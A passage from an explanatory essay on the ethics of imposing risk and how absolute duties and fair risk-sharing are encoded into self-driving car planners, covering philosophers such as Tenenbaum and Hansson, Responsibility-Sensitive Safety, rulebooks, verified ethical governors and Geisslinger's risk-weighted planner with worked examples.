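The allowance also depends on whose acts count toward the total. Huemer observed that a juror who had taken part in one doubtful conviction would need stronger evidence at the next trial. Similarly, a car that had passed many pedestrians in the morning would have to drive more cautiously in the evening. A company could relax its limit a hundredfold by dividing its fleet among 100 subsidiaries.

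Tarsney argued instead that deontologists should judge each choice separately. They already hold that a person shouldn't tell one lie to avoid telling five later, so they don't trade one choice against another, and they need not add up risks across choices either. On this view, a marksman who kills both skiers with one bullet has still made two choices. But if the marksman has no way to shoot them separately, there is only one choice, and the rule forbids it because the risk is 1.2 per cent. Tarsney accepted this odd result as a drawback of the view. The drawback is greater for a fleet, because a rule that applies only to single manoeuvres provides no reason to prefer a fleet that hits ten people a year to one that hits a thousand.

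In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) rejected numerical limits in favour of rules about kinds of act. Killing, endangering someone and imposing a trivial risk each have their own rule. Endangering someone requires a very significant benefit, while a small benefit can justify a trivial risk. In one example, a truck driver wants to take a short cut across farmland where children often play, but the cab is too high for him to see them. He may not take it to sell wheat, or even to deliver food to famine victims. But at harvest time, when the children are strictly kept away, he should take it to deliver the food.

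Probability matters in this example, but Tenenbaum argued that other things matter too. A poor shot who fires at someone from ten metres may be less likely to kill them than a mediocre driver who gives them a lift home, yet only the shooting counts as endangering them.

Tenenbaum also thought that a series of acts can amount to an act of a different kind. Running a justice system is a different kind of act from holding a trial, so it is not necessarily wrong even though it will almost certainly punish somebody innocent. But firing six revolvers at someone, each with one bullet in six chambers, is no better than firing one revolver with four bullets in it. The chance of a shot going off is about 67 per cent either way.

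A fleet could fall on either side of this line. It provides a public service, as courts do, but it also resembles another of Tenenbaum's cases, in which an office worker brings a dog to work. An unknown colleague has a severe allergy, and the dog would be dangerous only if it got stuck in a lift with that colleague. The risk is trivial until the worker becomes the lift operator and rides with the dog all day. Tenenbaum concluded that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act is permissible, and so gave up the principle that two rights don't make a wrong.

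For a car, the most useful part of this approach is the duty to find out. Tenenbaum argued that a host who doesn't know whether a guest is vegetarian should ask rather than cook according to the odds. A car that slows down to get a better look at a dark shape does much the same. The difficulty comes if the car still hasn't identified the shape at the last point where it can stop. Software can't apply the word "endangering" until an engineer has decided which readings and speeds count, and that decision will probably reintroduce a numerical threshold.

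### Weighing the duty by its probability

Huemer's own solution was to give up absolute duties. If certainly breaking a duty counts against an act with weight W, a probability p of breaking it counts with weight p × W. These weights add up consistently, so it makes no difference whether the marksman uses one bullet or two. The fleet's 100 expected collisions have a weight of 100 × W, which the company must compare with the benefits of a billion manoeuvres.

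This has the same form as an expected-cost threshold, except that W can be much larger than the economic value of a life, because hitting someone is a wrong as well as a loss. If W were 100 times the official US value, it would take about 11 billion 20-second delays to outweigh one death. A weight that large may be enough for most cases in practice, but enough saved time would still justify killing someone.

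The duty can stay absolute in cases of certainty if the benefits are capped. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives can never count for more than 100 points in total, while killing an innocent person counts for −1,000. Nobody may knowingly kill one person to save any number of others, but a risk of up to 10 per cent of killing someone may be acceptable if it saves enough lives. This threshold follows from the ratio of 100 to 1,000, so it is less arbitrary than one that is simply stipulated.

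With a fleet, though, the result depends on what the cap covers. If it covers each manoeuvre separately, the benefits of a billion manoeuvres can add up to 100 billion points, enough to offset 100 million deaths, and the duty is no longer absolute. If it covers everything the fleet does, the benefits can't exceed 100 points, while 100 fatal collisions would count for −100,000, so the fleet would have to stay off the road.

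Tenenbaum also objected to multiplying an act's wrongness by its probability. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, it isn't obvious that a 2 per cent chance of telling a lie is twice as disrespectful as a 1 per cent chance. Engineers need some way to rank a planner's paths, which makes the formula convenient but doesn't justify it.

### Imposing risk on someone who never rides

These replies are mostly about how large a risk may be, but the ethics of imposing risk is also about what the person at risk gets in return. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation. He considered a limit that varies with the seriousness of the harm, but saw difficulties with it. Such a limit would cap the danger each passing car poses to the man who walks to the shops, but it would not require the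 company to offer him anything.

A pedestrian put at risk by a car will probably never be hit, and philosophers disagree about whether the risk alone harms him. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* considers a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian who never notices the car. The article rejects three recent attempts to show that the risk itself can be a harm, but accepts that the driver may still have wronged the pedestrian. If the car does kill him, the size of the risk may still matter. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, argued that a killing is more seriously wrong the more probable it was. On this view, a company whose car drove on despite a 5 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian, and killed him, would have wronged him more seriously than if the chance had been one in 10 million.

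Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary traffic meets this condition for most road users, because they benefit from being allowed to impose similar risks on others. A pedestrian who doesn't ride in robotaxis would have to benefit from them in some other way. The fleet passes Hansson's test if it lowers the pedestrian's overall risk by replacing more dangerous human drivers on the street, but fails if it mainly adds traffic, because the pedestrian then bears extra risk without any benefit. Read strictly, the principle lets anyone the system leaves worse off veto it, and few transport systems could meet that standard.

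Contractualists, who ask which rules nobody could reasonably reject, disagree about when to judge a risk. Some judge it beforehand, by each person's prospects. People often accept small risks for small benefits, as when they save half an hour by cycling to a shop instead of walking. On this view, the man can object if the fleet's risk to him outweighs its benefit to him, but a modest benefit, such as cheaper deliveries, might be enough to justify the risk.

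Other contractualists judge the risk by what actually happens to each person. If the man is one of the 100 people hit, he may die, whereas without the fleet no rider would have lost more than some time. His complaint is by far the strongest, and most contractualists don't think many small benefits can add up to outweigh it. This view protects him well, but it also rules out most ordinary driving. It could still permit ambulances, because some patients would die without them.

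An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the best argument against deontology is about suitcases*, argues for judging an act by the odds people face before anyone knows who will be harmed. Three people are inside suitcases, one on a bridge and two on the railway track below, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would stop a train and save the two on the track. Each person's chance of dying would fall from two in three to one in three, so all three should want the push. The argument relies on everyone facing the same odds. A city where people regularly switch between riding and walking comes close to that, but someone who never rides faces different odds because they know they will always be the pedestrian.

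In *One by one*, Steuwer defends a form of contractualism that discounts a harm only by its objective risk, meaning roughly the chance that exists in the world rather than in somebody's estimate. If a man has collapsed in the road, the car may calculate only a 0.5 per cent chance that the dark shape ahead is a person, but it will almost certainly hit him if it drives on. His complaint would therefore keep nearly its full strength. The software can't use this directly, since it has only the estimate, but it undermines the excuse that the risk to him was only 0.5 per cent.

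In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024), Martin Smith distinguishes two kinds of risk. One is the probability of harm, and the other depends on how abnormal events would have to be for harm to result. A robotaxi that passes the man at a safe distance will hit him only if something abnormal happens, such as a burst tyre. He might have no complaint about this kind of risk even if thousands of cars pass him, because abnormality need not add up as probabilities do. But this approach could leave him with very little protection after a fall, because a person lying in the road is abnormal and the normal explanation for a low, dark shape is debris.

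## How can prohibitions be written into the driving software?

Philosophers disagree about what an absolute duty requires of a car that is never certain, but an engineer still has to put the duty into a form that a planner can use. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2015) proposed treating duties as constraints and consequences as costs. Other engineers have since worked out how to express careful driving as minimum distances, rank rules that a car may have to break, and prove that software follows its rules.

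### Duties as constraints

Gerdes and Thornton started from optimal control, a method that engineers first developed for rockets. In their simplest example, the car follows a path down the middle of its lane and the software minimises

cost = C₁ × (sum of squared distances from the path) + C₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle)

C₁ and C₂ are weights. Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray further from the path. A designer could add pedestrians to this formula by weighting a collision a million times as heavily as a turn of the wheel. Gerdes and Thornton advised against this because such extreme ratios can make the calculation unstable and the car's movements erratic. They also thought a weight obscured the designer's priorities, since nobody means to trade a pedestrian's safety for smoother steering at any ratio. A constraint instead excludes every path that hits someone.

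One proposal ranks three constraints. The car should avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists above all, then other vehicles, then any other object. The rules refer to collisions rather than injuries because a car can't reliably predict injuries, and because acting on such predictions can have perverse results. In an example from the engineer Noah Goodall, a car chooses to hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet because one without a helmet would be more likely to die.

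Gerdes and Thornton treated traffic laws as costs because drivers routinely bend them, for instance by crossing a double line to pass a parked car. Suppose a van is blocking the lane on a two-lane road, and the car can either wait or cross the centre line to pass it. Every 10 seconds of expected delay adds 1 point to an option's cost, and a constraint forbids hitting oncoming traffic.

| Treatment of the centre line | Van will leave in 30 seconds | Van will leave in 10 minutes |
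|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Waits | Waits |
| Crossing costs 6 points | Waits | Crosses when the other lane is clear |
| Crossing costs 1,000 points | Waits | Waits |

A penalty of 1,000 points works as a prohibition during short waits, but if the van broke down, the car would cross the line once it expected to wait nearly three hours. Under the hard constraint, it would stay until somebody moved the van. When Gerdes and Thornton simulated a blocked lane, the car with hard boundaries stopped and blocked the traffic behind it. With a low penalty for crossing the centre line, it passed on the left. Where a human driver couldn't see far enough to overtake, Gerdes and Thornton kept that penalty high and let the car use the hard shoulder.

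Constraints can also conflict, as when the only way to miss a cyclist is to hit a parked car. Gerdes and Thornton addressed this with soft constraints, which hold in normal conditions but become very high costs when no path satisfies every rule. The weights on these costs determine which rules the car gives up first. This guarantees that the planner finds a path, but it brings back large weights and reduces a duty to one cost among others in exactly the situations where the duty matters most. It also doesn't help with the van. Waiting breaks no rule, so the car will pass only if the designer has set the cost of crossing low enough relative to the cost of delay.

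A similar conversion happens in learned driving. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a network by trial and error to drive well while keeping the total risk to all road users under a limit. The training procedure subtracts λ × (risk − limit) from the network's reward, raising λ when the risk is over the limit and lowering it when the risk is under. The trained network posed less risk than the methods they compared it with. But the limit applies to the average risk over many decisions, so a single manoeuvre can exceed it. The finished network also doesn't store the limit, so its ethics are closer to implicit than explicit.

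### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

"Do not hit anyone" is hard to use as a constraint because the planner needs a definition of "too close". Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) addressed this with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, a driving-technology company owned by Intel. They wanted rules they could prove safe because road tests would take about 30 billion miles to show that a car causes less than one death per billion hours of driving, and the tests would have to be repeated after any change to the software.

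No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. One that is boxed in by traffic on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash, and it interprets the legal duty of care, the duty to act with reasonable care when others could get hurt, through five rules:

- Don't run into the vehicle in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
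- Don't insist on right of way when another road user fails to give it.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance:

d = v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b) − u² ÷ (2 × B)

- d is the smallest safe gap between the car and the vehicle in front. If the formula gives a negative number, d is zero.
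- v is the car's speed, and u is the speed of the vehicle in front.
- ρ (rho) is the car's response time.
- a is the most the car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least it will brake afterwards.
- B is the most the vehicle in front might brake.

The formula assumes the worst case within these limits, in which the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still speeding up, and the car behind then brakes only as hard as it is required to.

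Suppose a car is travelling at 11.2 metres per second (25 mph) towards a stationary obstacle. Its response time is 0.5 seconds, during which it might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and it will then brake at 4 metres per second squared. During the response time it covers 5.85 metres and reaches 12.2 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes 12.2² ÷ 8, or 18.6 metres, so the minimum distance is about 24.5 metres. If the obstacle were a car moving at the same speed and able to brake at 8 metres per second squared, it would travel 7.8 metres before stopping. Subtracting that reduces the minimum distance to about 16.6 metres. At 50 km/h, the car approaching the dark shape would need about 35 metres.

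When the gap falls below d, the car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called the proper response, which is to brake by at least b once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. This provably prevents a collision with the vehicle in front, because the two can't collide without first getting closer than d, and when the gap first reaches d, the car still has just enough room for the proper response. A similar rule covers sideways distance, and a situation counts as dangerous only when the car is too close in both directions. The car calculates a separate limit on its acceleration for every vehicle around it and obeys the strictest.

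Engineers can add the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to a car without rewriting its planner. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a monitor that continuously checks whether the car is keeping a safe distance. If it isn't, the monitor hands control to a simple program that carries out the proper response, then returns control to the planner once the gap is comfortably safe. The main planner can then be a neural network that nobody fully understands. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that RSS prevents collisions between vehicles travelling one behind the other. Its method carries the proof over to working code. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restated RSS in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, as an obligation not to drive aggressively and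 a permission to drive assertively.

### Pedestrians in view and out of sight

RSS treats pedestrians much like vehicles but with different values for reaction time and acceleration. If a person standing in a residential street might take half a second to react, and can speed up and slow down at 2 metres per second squared, they could move 50 centimetres before stopping. The car must be able to make its proper response without coming within 50 centimetres of them.

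Who has priority depends on the street. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority and cars must yield. On a road with a pavement, the car may assume that people on the pavement will stay there, and it can pass a crossing at normal speed if pedestrians have a red light. If someone steps out while the car is far enough away to stop, it has to brake. If the car is too close to stop, it could hit them, but under RSS it isn't responsible.

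The basic rule is that the car must act as though any hidden place might contain someone moving at any possible speed. Taken literally, this would stop the car from ever passing a row of parked cars, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let it ignore "unreasonable" situations, including hidden road users who move faster than a set limit. They also let it assume that a hidden pedestrian won't suddenly cut in front of it.

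The limit on speed determines how slowly the car has to go. Suppose a child behind a parked car needs t seconds to reach the car's path. To be safe at every distance, the car must either get past that point before the child arrives or be able to stop short of it. Ignoring any acceleration during the response time, this requires

v × ρ + v² ÷ (2 × b) ≤ v × t

which simplifies to v ≤ 2 × b × (t − ρ). With the same braking and response time as before, and 2 metres between the child and the car's path, the result is:

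| Assumed top speed of a hidden child | Time to reach the car's path | Highest safe speed for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre per second (slow walk) | 2 seconds | 12 metres per second (27 mph) |
| 2 metres per second (jog) | 1 second | 4 metres per second (9 mph) |

A car at 17 mph, the speed of the Waymo in Santa Monica, would comply only if it could assume that hidden children emerge at no more than about 1.4 metres per second, an adult's walking pace. The girl in Santa Monica was running. Whether a car that hits a running child has broken the rule therefore depends on the maximum speed that somebody chose in advance for hidden children. Near a school, a maximum of walking pace would be hard to defend. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought regulators should help set such values.

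### What the proof assumes

The guarantee also depends on other people's driving. If every road user follows RSS, there are no collisions, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called "utopia". On real roads, the car has to assume that the vehicle in front won't brake harder than B. If B is too low, some vehicles will sometimes brake harder than the car assumes. If B is extremely high, the car has to treat everything ahead as though it could stop instantly, so it can't keep up with normal traffic.

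Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found another gap in the distance formula. It compares only where the two vehicles stop, so it can miss a collision that happens while both are still braking. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second is approaching a loaded lorry travelling at 20. The car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, but the lorry can manage only 2. The car needs 71 metres to stop, including its response time, and the lorry needs 100, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the car would close the gap by about 15 metres before slowing to the lorry's speed. The original proof had assumed that the vehicle in front has the better brakes. Koopman and colleagues added a check for this case to the formula.

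Other problems are harder to solve. A safe following distance depends on unknowns: the grip of the road under each tyre, the condition of the car's brakes and how well the vehicle in front can stop. Koopman and colleagues calculated that at 25 metres per second (56 mph), a car with good grip needs to stay about 40 metres behind another with good grip, but 727 metres behind if it is on ice and the car in front has excellent grip. A single distance that covered every road would be too long to be useful on a dry summer day. A proof about the real world can also never be complete, because there is always some chance of a run of bad sensor measurements.

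Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already allowed for different values on wet or icy roads. Koopman and colleagues extended this idea by dividing driving conditions into many small categories, such as a flat, dry motorway or an icy hill, and proving safety separately for the worst case in each. Intel funded the work and employed one of the three researchers, so it was partly the company's own reply. The car still has to determine which category it is in, and it can use circumstantial evidence. For example, if a ball rolls into the street, the car should slow right down because a child may follow. An advantage of this approach is that the worst case in each category can be tested on a track, but a proof for dry roads does not ensure safety if the car fails to detect ice.

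RSS can also assign blame in odd ways. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that a vehicle may help someone by departing from the proper response. For example, if a driver brakes harder than the limit B to save a child and is then hit from behind, RSS holds that driver responsible for the collision because braking that hard broke its rules.

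Researchers continue to adapt the model. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous situations for testing cars, treats the RSS distances as deliberately cautious and replaces them with physical limits. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that run some of their computing on remote machines. Any connection delay lengthens the response time, and at 25 mph an extra tenth of a second adds nearly 2 metres to the 24.5.

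### Rulebooks

RSS covers safe distances but offers little guidance when a car has to break one rule to keep another. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described a method for such conflicts in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, and they used it on driverless cars at the company nuTonomy.

In a rulebook, each rule is a formula that scores how badly a possible outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. The score for a speed limit might be the number of seconds the car spends above 45 km/h, perhaps multiplied by how far it exceeds the limit. The score for a rule against harming people might be the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone will still slow down as much as possible. Uber's car in Tempe had no such rule, and did not brake hard for a collision it could no longer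 prevent. A rulebook only compares outcomes, so it always leaves the car a least bad path.

The rules are partially ordered, which means that some pairs may not be ranked. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates a higher-ranked rule less.

Suppose a car is passing a parked van and can take two paths. One stays in the lane and passes 0.6 metres from the van. The other crosses the centre line by 0.6 metres and passes 1.2 metres from the van. The rulebook has three rules, each scored in metres.

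| Rule | Stay in lane | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance: keep 1 metre from obstacles | 0.4 | 0 |
| Lane keeping: stay inside the line | 0 | 0.6 |
| Length: add no distance to the trip | 0 | 0.1 |

The car crosses the line if clearance ranks first and stays in the lane if lane keeping ranks first. Censi and colleagues got the same two results when they tried both rankings on their planner for a Renault Zoe.

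Now suppose clearance and lane keeping both rank above length but have no ranking between them. Staying in the lane is worse for clearance, crossing the line is worse for lane keeping, and no higher rule makes up for either. Neither path is at least as good as the other, so the rulebook leaves the choice open. Staying in the lane is shorter, but the length rule can't settle the choice because it ranks below both of the rules in conflict.

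Censi and colleagues considered this gap useful because a regulator could fix only the rankings it cares about and leave manufacturers to add others until the planner had a complete order. They proved that adding a ranking, or a new rule at the bottom, never reverses a preference the rulebook already contains. Developers can also put two rules on the same level and merge them into a weighted sum, where the lower score wins. If clearance and lane keeping count equally, staying in the lane scores 0.4 and crossing scores 0.6, so the car stays. If clearance counts double, the scores are 0.8 and 0.6, so it crosses. Merging therefore brings back the weights of an ordinary cost function, but only among rules that the designer is willing to trade against each other.

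In another of their experiments, the ranking of the rules determined which vehicle the car planned to hit. They fed the planner false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were coming slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and couldn't stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car planned to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault, the car planned to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side, even though the impact would be faster.

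In 2019 nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. The right order of priority among rules can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of tests for driving software, sorts rules into groups whose priority can change, so that an ambulance on duty may rank making progress above staying on its side of the road.

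The original method compares outcomes as if they were certain. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends it to paths with uncertain outcomes, where strict rankings face the philosophical problem of tiny probabilities. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) applies the extended method to controlling a vehicle, and notes that weighted sums and strict rankings are both special cases of a rulebook. A weighted sum puts every rule on the same level, and a strict ranking puts one rule on each level. Speed also matters, because a car has to compare paths many times a second. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) addresses this with tiers of soft constraints, much as Gerdes and Thornton had suggested.

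### Agents with verified choices

Writing a good rule doesn't ensure that the software will follow it. A program with hundreds of interacting conditions may break the rule under one combination of them, and testers may never try that combination.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, describe an ethical "governor" for robots, a separate component that checks the robot's options before it acts. The governor predicts the result of each option, compares the results using a set of safety and ethical rules, and removes all but the best options. They wrote the governor in a form that a model checker, a program that examines every state another program can reach, can analyse.

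Suppose a car's software holds four yes-or-no beliefs: whether a person is ahead, whether that person is too close to stop for, whether a vehicle is in the next lane, and whether a person is on the hard shoulder. Its rules rank hitting a person as worse than hitting a vehicle, and hitting a vehicle as worse than leaving the lane. The model checker goes through all 16 combinations of beliefs and checks that the car never chooses an option it believes to be worse than another available one. If it finds an exception, it reports the combination that caused it. With 30 such beliefs there are more than a billion combinations, so engineers usually have to simplify the program before they can check it.

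The proof is about the program's choices given its beliefs. In later work, Dennis, Fisher and two other colleagues had an agent rank whole plans by ethical principles. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes the result as showing that the agent selects the most ethical plan available under a specified policy. This result is limited because the policy may be bad, the best plan may not be among those available, and the agent's beliefs may be false. The proof would still hold if a car drove over a person because it believed they were a cardboard box.

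Verifying the decision program still rules out an important kind of failure. If a verified car hits someone, investigators know that the fault lay in its information, its options or its policy, and they don't have to search the program for an unforeseen combination. But engineers can't extend the proof to the whole car. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes full verification as unrealistic for complex systems, partly because of their size and partly because some components, such as neural networks, don't work with symbols.

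Among newer work on verification, *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) models risk-based ethical decisions as Petri nets, diagrams of states and the steps between them that software can check mathematically. This suits driving better than yes-or-no beliefs do, since driving mostly involves degrees of risk. *Formal Raising* proposes checking an AI system against ethical rules throughout its development, with adjustable priorities and an explanation whenever two rules conflict.

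### Terms that perception must supply

All these methods rely on the car's perception system to identify the things their rules mention. Gerdes and Thornton's highest-priority constraint protects pedestrians and cyclists, so the software has to recognize them. If it labels a person lying in the road as debris, that person falls under the lowest-priority constraint, which the car may break to avoid hitting another vehicle. With the same error, a rulebook that scores the energy transferred to human bodies would give running over that person a score of zero.

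Wrong labels affect RSS less, because it requires the same distance from any stationary obstacle. But the car still has to detect the obstacle and place it correctly. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, pointed out that RSS can't prevent a car from hitting a vehicle it has failed to detect. In Tempe, Uber's software detected the woman but did not place her in the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was about 30 metres away. With the values from the worked example, a car travelling at the Uber car's speed would have needed about 66 metres. A distance rule that relied on Uber's software would have taken effect too late to prevent the collision.

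The law requires finer distinctions than perception software usually makes. In *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) grouped the objects and places in the German traffic code by what a driver must do about them. They needed 39 categories, but the driving datasets they reviewed, which are used to train object detectors, had at most 23, often defined differently. Mori and colleagues found that most confusions between the legal categories would lead the car to break a rule.

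Mori and colleagues found only two places in their scheme where a car could apply the stricter rule when unsure, because most categories call for different behaviour, not just more or less care. An engineer can instead write the uncertainty into the rule, for example by requiring the car to protect anything with at least a 0.5 per cent chance of being a person. The rule then no longer depends on the label "pedestrian", but the perception system still has to supply an accurate probability.

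## How can rules for sharing risk between people be written into the driving software?

Paths that all obey the rules can still divide the remaining danger differently between people. When a car passes between a lorry and a cyclist, moving closer to the lorry reduces the danger to the cyclist but increases the danger to the car's own passenger. Hard constraints and rulebooks can exclude or rank paths, but they don't by themselves define a fair division of risk.

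Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned several principles of fairness into formulas that a planner can use. They worried that manufacturers would favour riders, because people prefer to travel in cars that put their own safety first. Their planner generates many possible paths, calculates the risk each poses to every road user, sets aside those that are too risky, and scores the rest. It looks two seconds ahead and repeats the process ten times a second.

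### Collision probability and harm

A neural network predicts a bell-shaped spread of positions for each road user over those two seconds. The planner then calculates how much of the spread overlaps the space the car would occupy. If 2 per cent of a pedestrian's spread falls within the car's outline, the chance of a collision at that moment is about 2 per cent.

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the probability of a serious injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed:

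Δv = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of road users A and B, α is the angle between their directions, and Δv is the change in A's speed. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by only 0.5. A second formula converts Δv into harm:

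H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the c values to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The value c_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. The model leaves out age, sex and property damage.

Risk at any moment is the chance of a collision multiplied by its harm. For a whole path, the planner uses each person's highest momentary risk, because the risks at successive moments overlap too much to add together.

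### Four principles and a cap

The planner scores the risks on a path in four ways, where R is one person's risk and N is the number of risks it compares:

- **Total:** J_B = the sum of all the risks ÷ N
- **Equality:** J_E = the sum of the differences between every pair of risks ÷ the number of pairs
- **Worst-off:** J_M = (the greatest harm anyone could suffer)^γ
- **Responsibility:** J_R = the sum of r × R, where r is a person's share of responsibility for the danger

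The worst-off score ignores how likely the harm is, so it would usually be far larger than the others. The exponent γ shrinks it to a similar size. The planner combines the four scores using weights, shown here in the corrected form from Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*:

risk cost = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − (w_B ÷ N) × J_R

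The last term makes responsible people count for less, so someone with an r of 0.5 counts half as much. People can be responsible because they broke traffic rules, drove a heavy vehicle, or had room to avoid the collision. To detect rule-breaking, the software maps everywhere a road user could physically and legally go, and assigns them responsibility for a collision outside that area.

This could be harsh on someone who has collapsed in a traffic lane, where pedestrians are not normally allowed to be. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledged that a careless pedestrian differs morally from one running for their life, and that the software has limited information about such differences. They left the values of r open and did not test this principle.

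The planner also caps the acceptable risk. If any path stays below the cap, the car must choose one that does. If none does, it takes the path with the lowest risk cost, ignoring comfort and progress. In one simulation, a car came up behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a cap it overtook, but with a cap of 0.0000001 it stayed behind, although it had no rule about overtaking. The cap worked because the software planned far enough ahead. In further tests, a one-second horizon was too short to assess the danger of overtaking properly.

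### Brake or steer wide?

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian who may step off the kerb, and a lorry is close behind. The car can brake, or it can keep its speed and steer wide of the pedestrian. Braking would make a collision with the pedestrian less severe, but the lorry might run into the back of the car. This example is invented, and it leaves out the risk to the lorry driver, who would barely feel the impact.

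| | Brake | Steer wide |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's risk | 1% × 0.3 = 0.003 | 0.5% × 0.8 = 0.004 |
| Rider's risk | 5% × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0 |
| Total score (average risk) | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Equality score (difference in risk) | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Greatest harm | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Lower scores are better, so the total principle favours steering wide, while the equality and worst-off principles favour braking. With an exponent of 25, the worst-off score is nearly zero for braking and about 0.0038 for steering.

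The weights then determine the outcome. Geisslinger estimated weights from an online survey and used 0.53 for the total, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. The table multiplies all costs by 1,000 to make them easier to read.

| Weights (total, equality, worst-off) | Exponent | Cost of braking | Cost of steering wide | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53, 0.12, 0.35 | 25 | 2.4 | 2.9 | Brake |
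| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 25 | 3.4 | 2.4 | Steer wide |
| 0.53, 0.12, 0.35 | 30 | 2.4 | 2.0 | Steer wide |

The last row has the same weights as the first and differs only in the exponent. A cap on each person's risk could also override the weights. If nobody's risk may exceed 0.0045, the car can't brake, because braking would put the rider's risk at 0.005.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving problems set in cities, on country roads and on motorways. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous, so accidents were much more common than on real roads. The baseline planner used for comparison ignored risk when scoring paths. A selfish planner counted only the risk to its own car, and three others each used a single principle.

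The table shows the total harm from all simulated accidents. The figures for people in other vehicles are the harm to everyone outside the car minus the harm to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users.

| Planner | Own car | Vulnerable road users | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Mixed principles | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
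| Total only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

The mixed planner more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users compared with the selfish planner. Overall harm fell by only about 2 per cent, because people in other vehicles and in the car itself suffered more. The mixed planner mainly shifted harm from vulnerable road users to people protected by a vehicle, as its designers intended.

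Nearly all of that effect came from the total principle. Used alone, it did almost as well for vulnerable road users and slightly better overall. The worst-off principle did badly alone, even for the people it is meant to protect, probably because it does not favor actions that make a collision less likely. These results are based on few accidents, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

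Adding a cap of 0.00001 reduced the mixed planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. A cap ten times stricter reduced it only to 12.73. Geisslinger attributed the smaller reduction to the simulation, in which other vehicles follow fixed paths and run into the back of a car that slows in front of them.

### Risk from another road user's position

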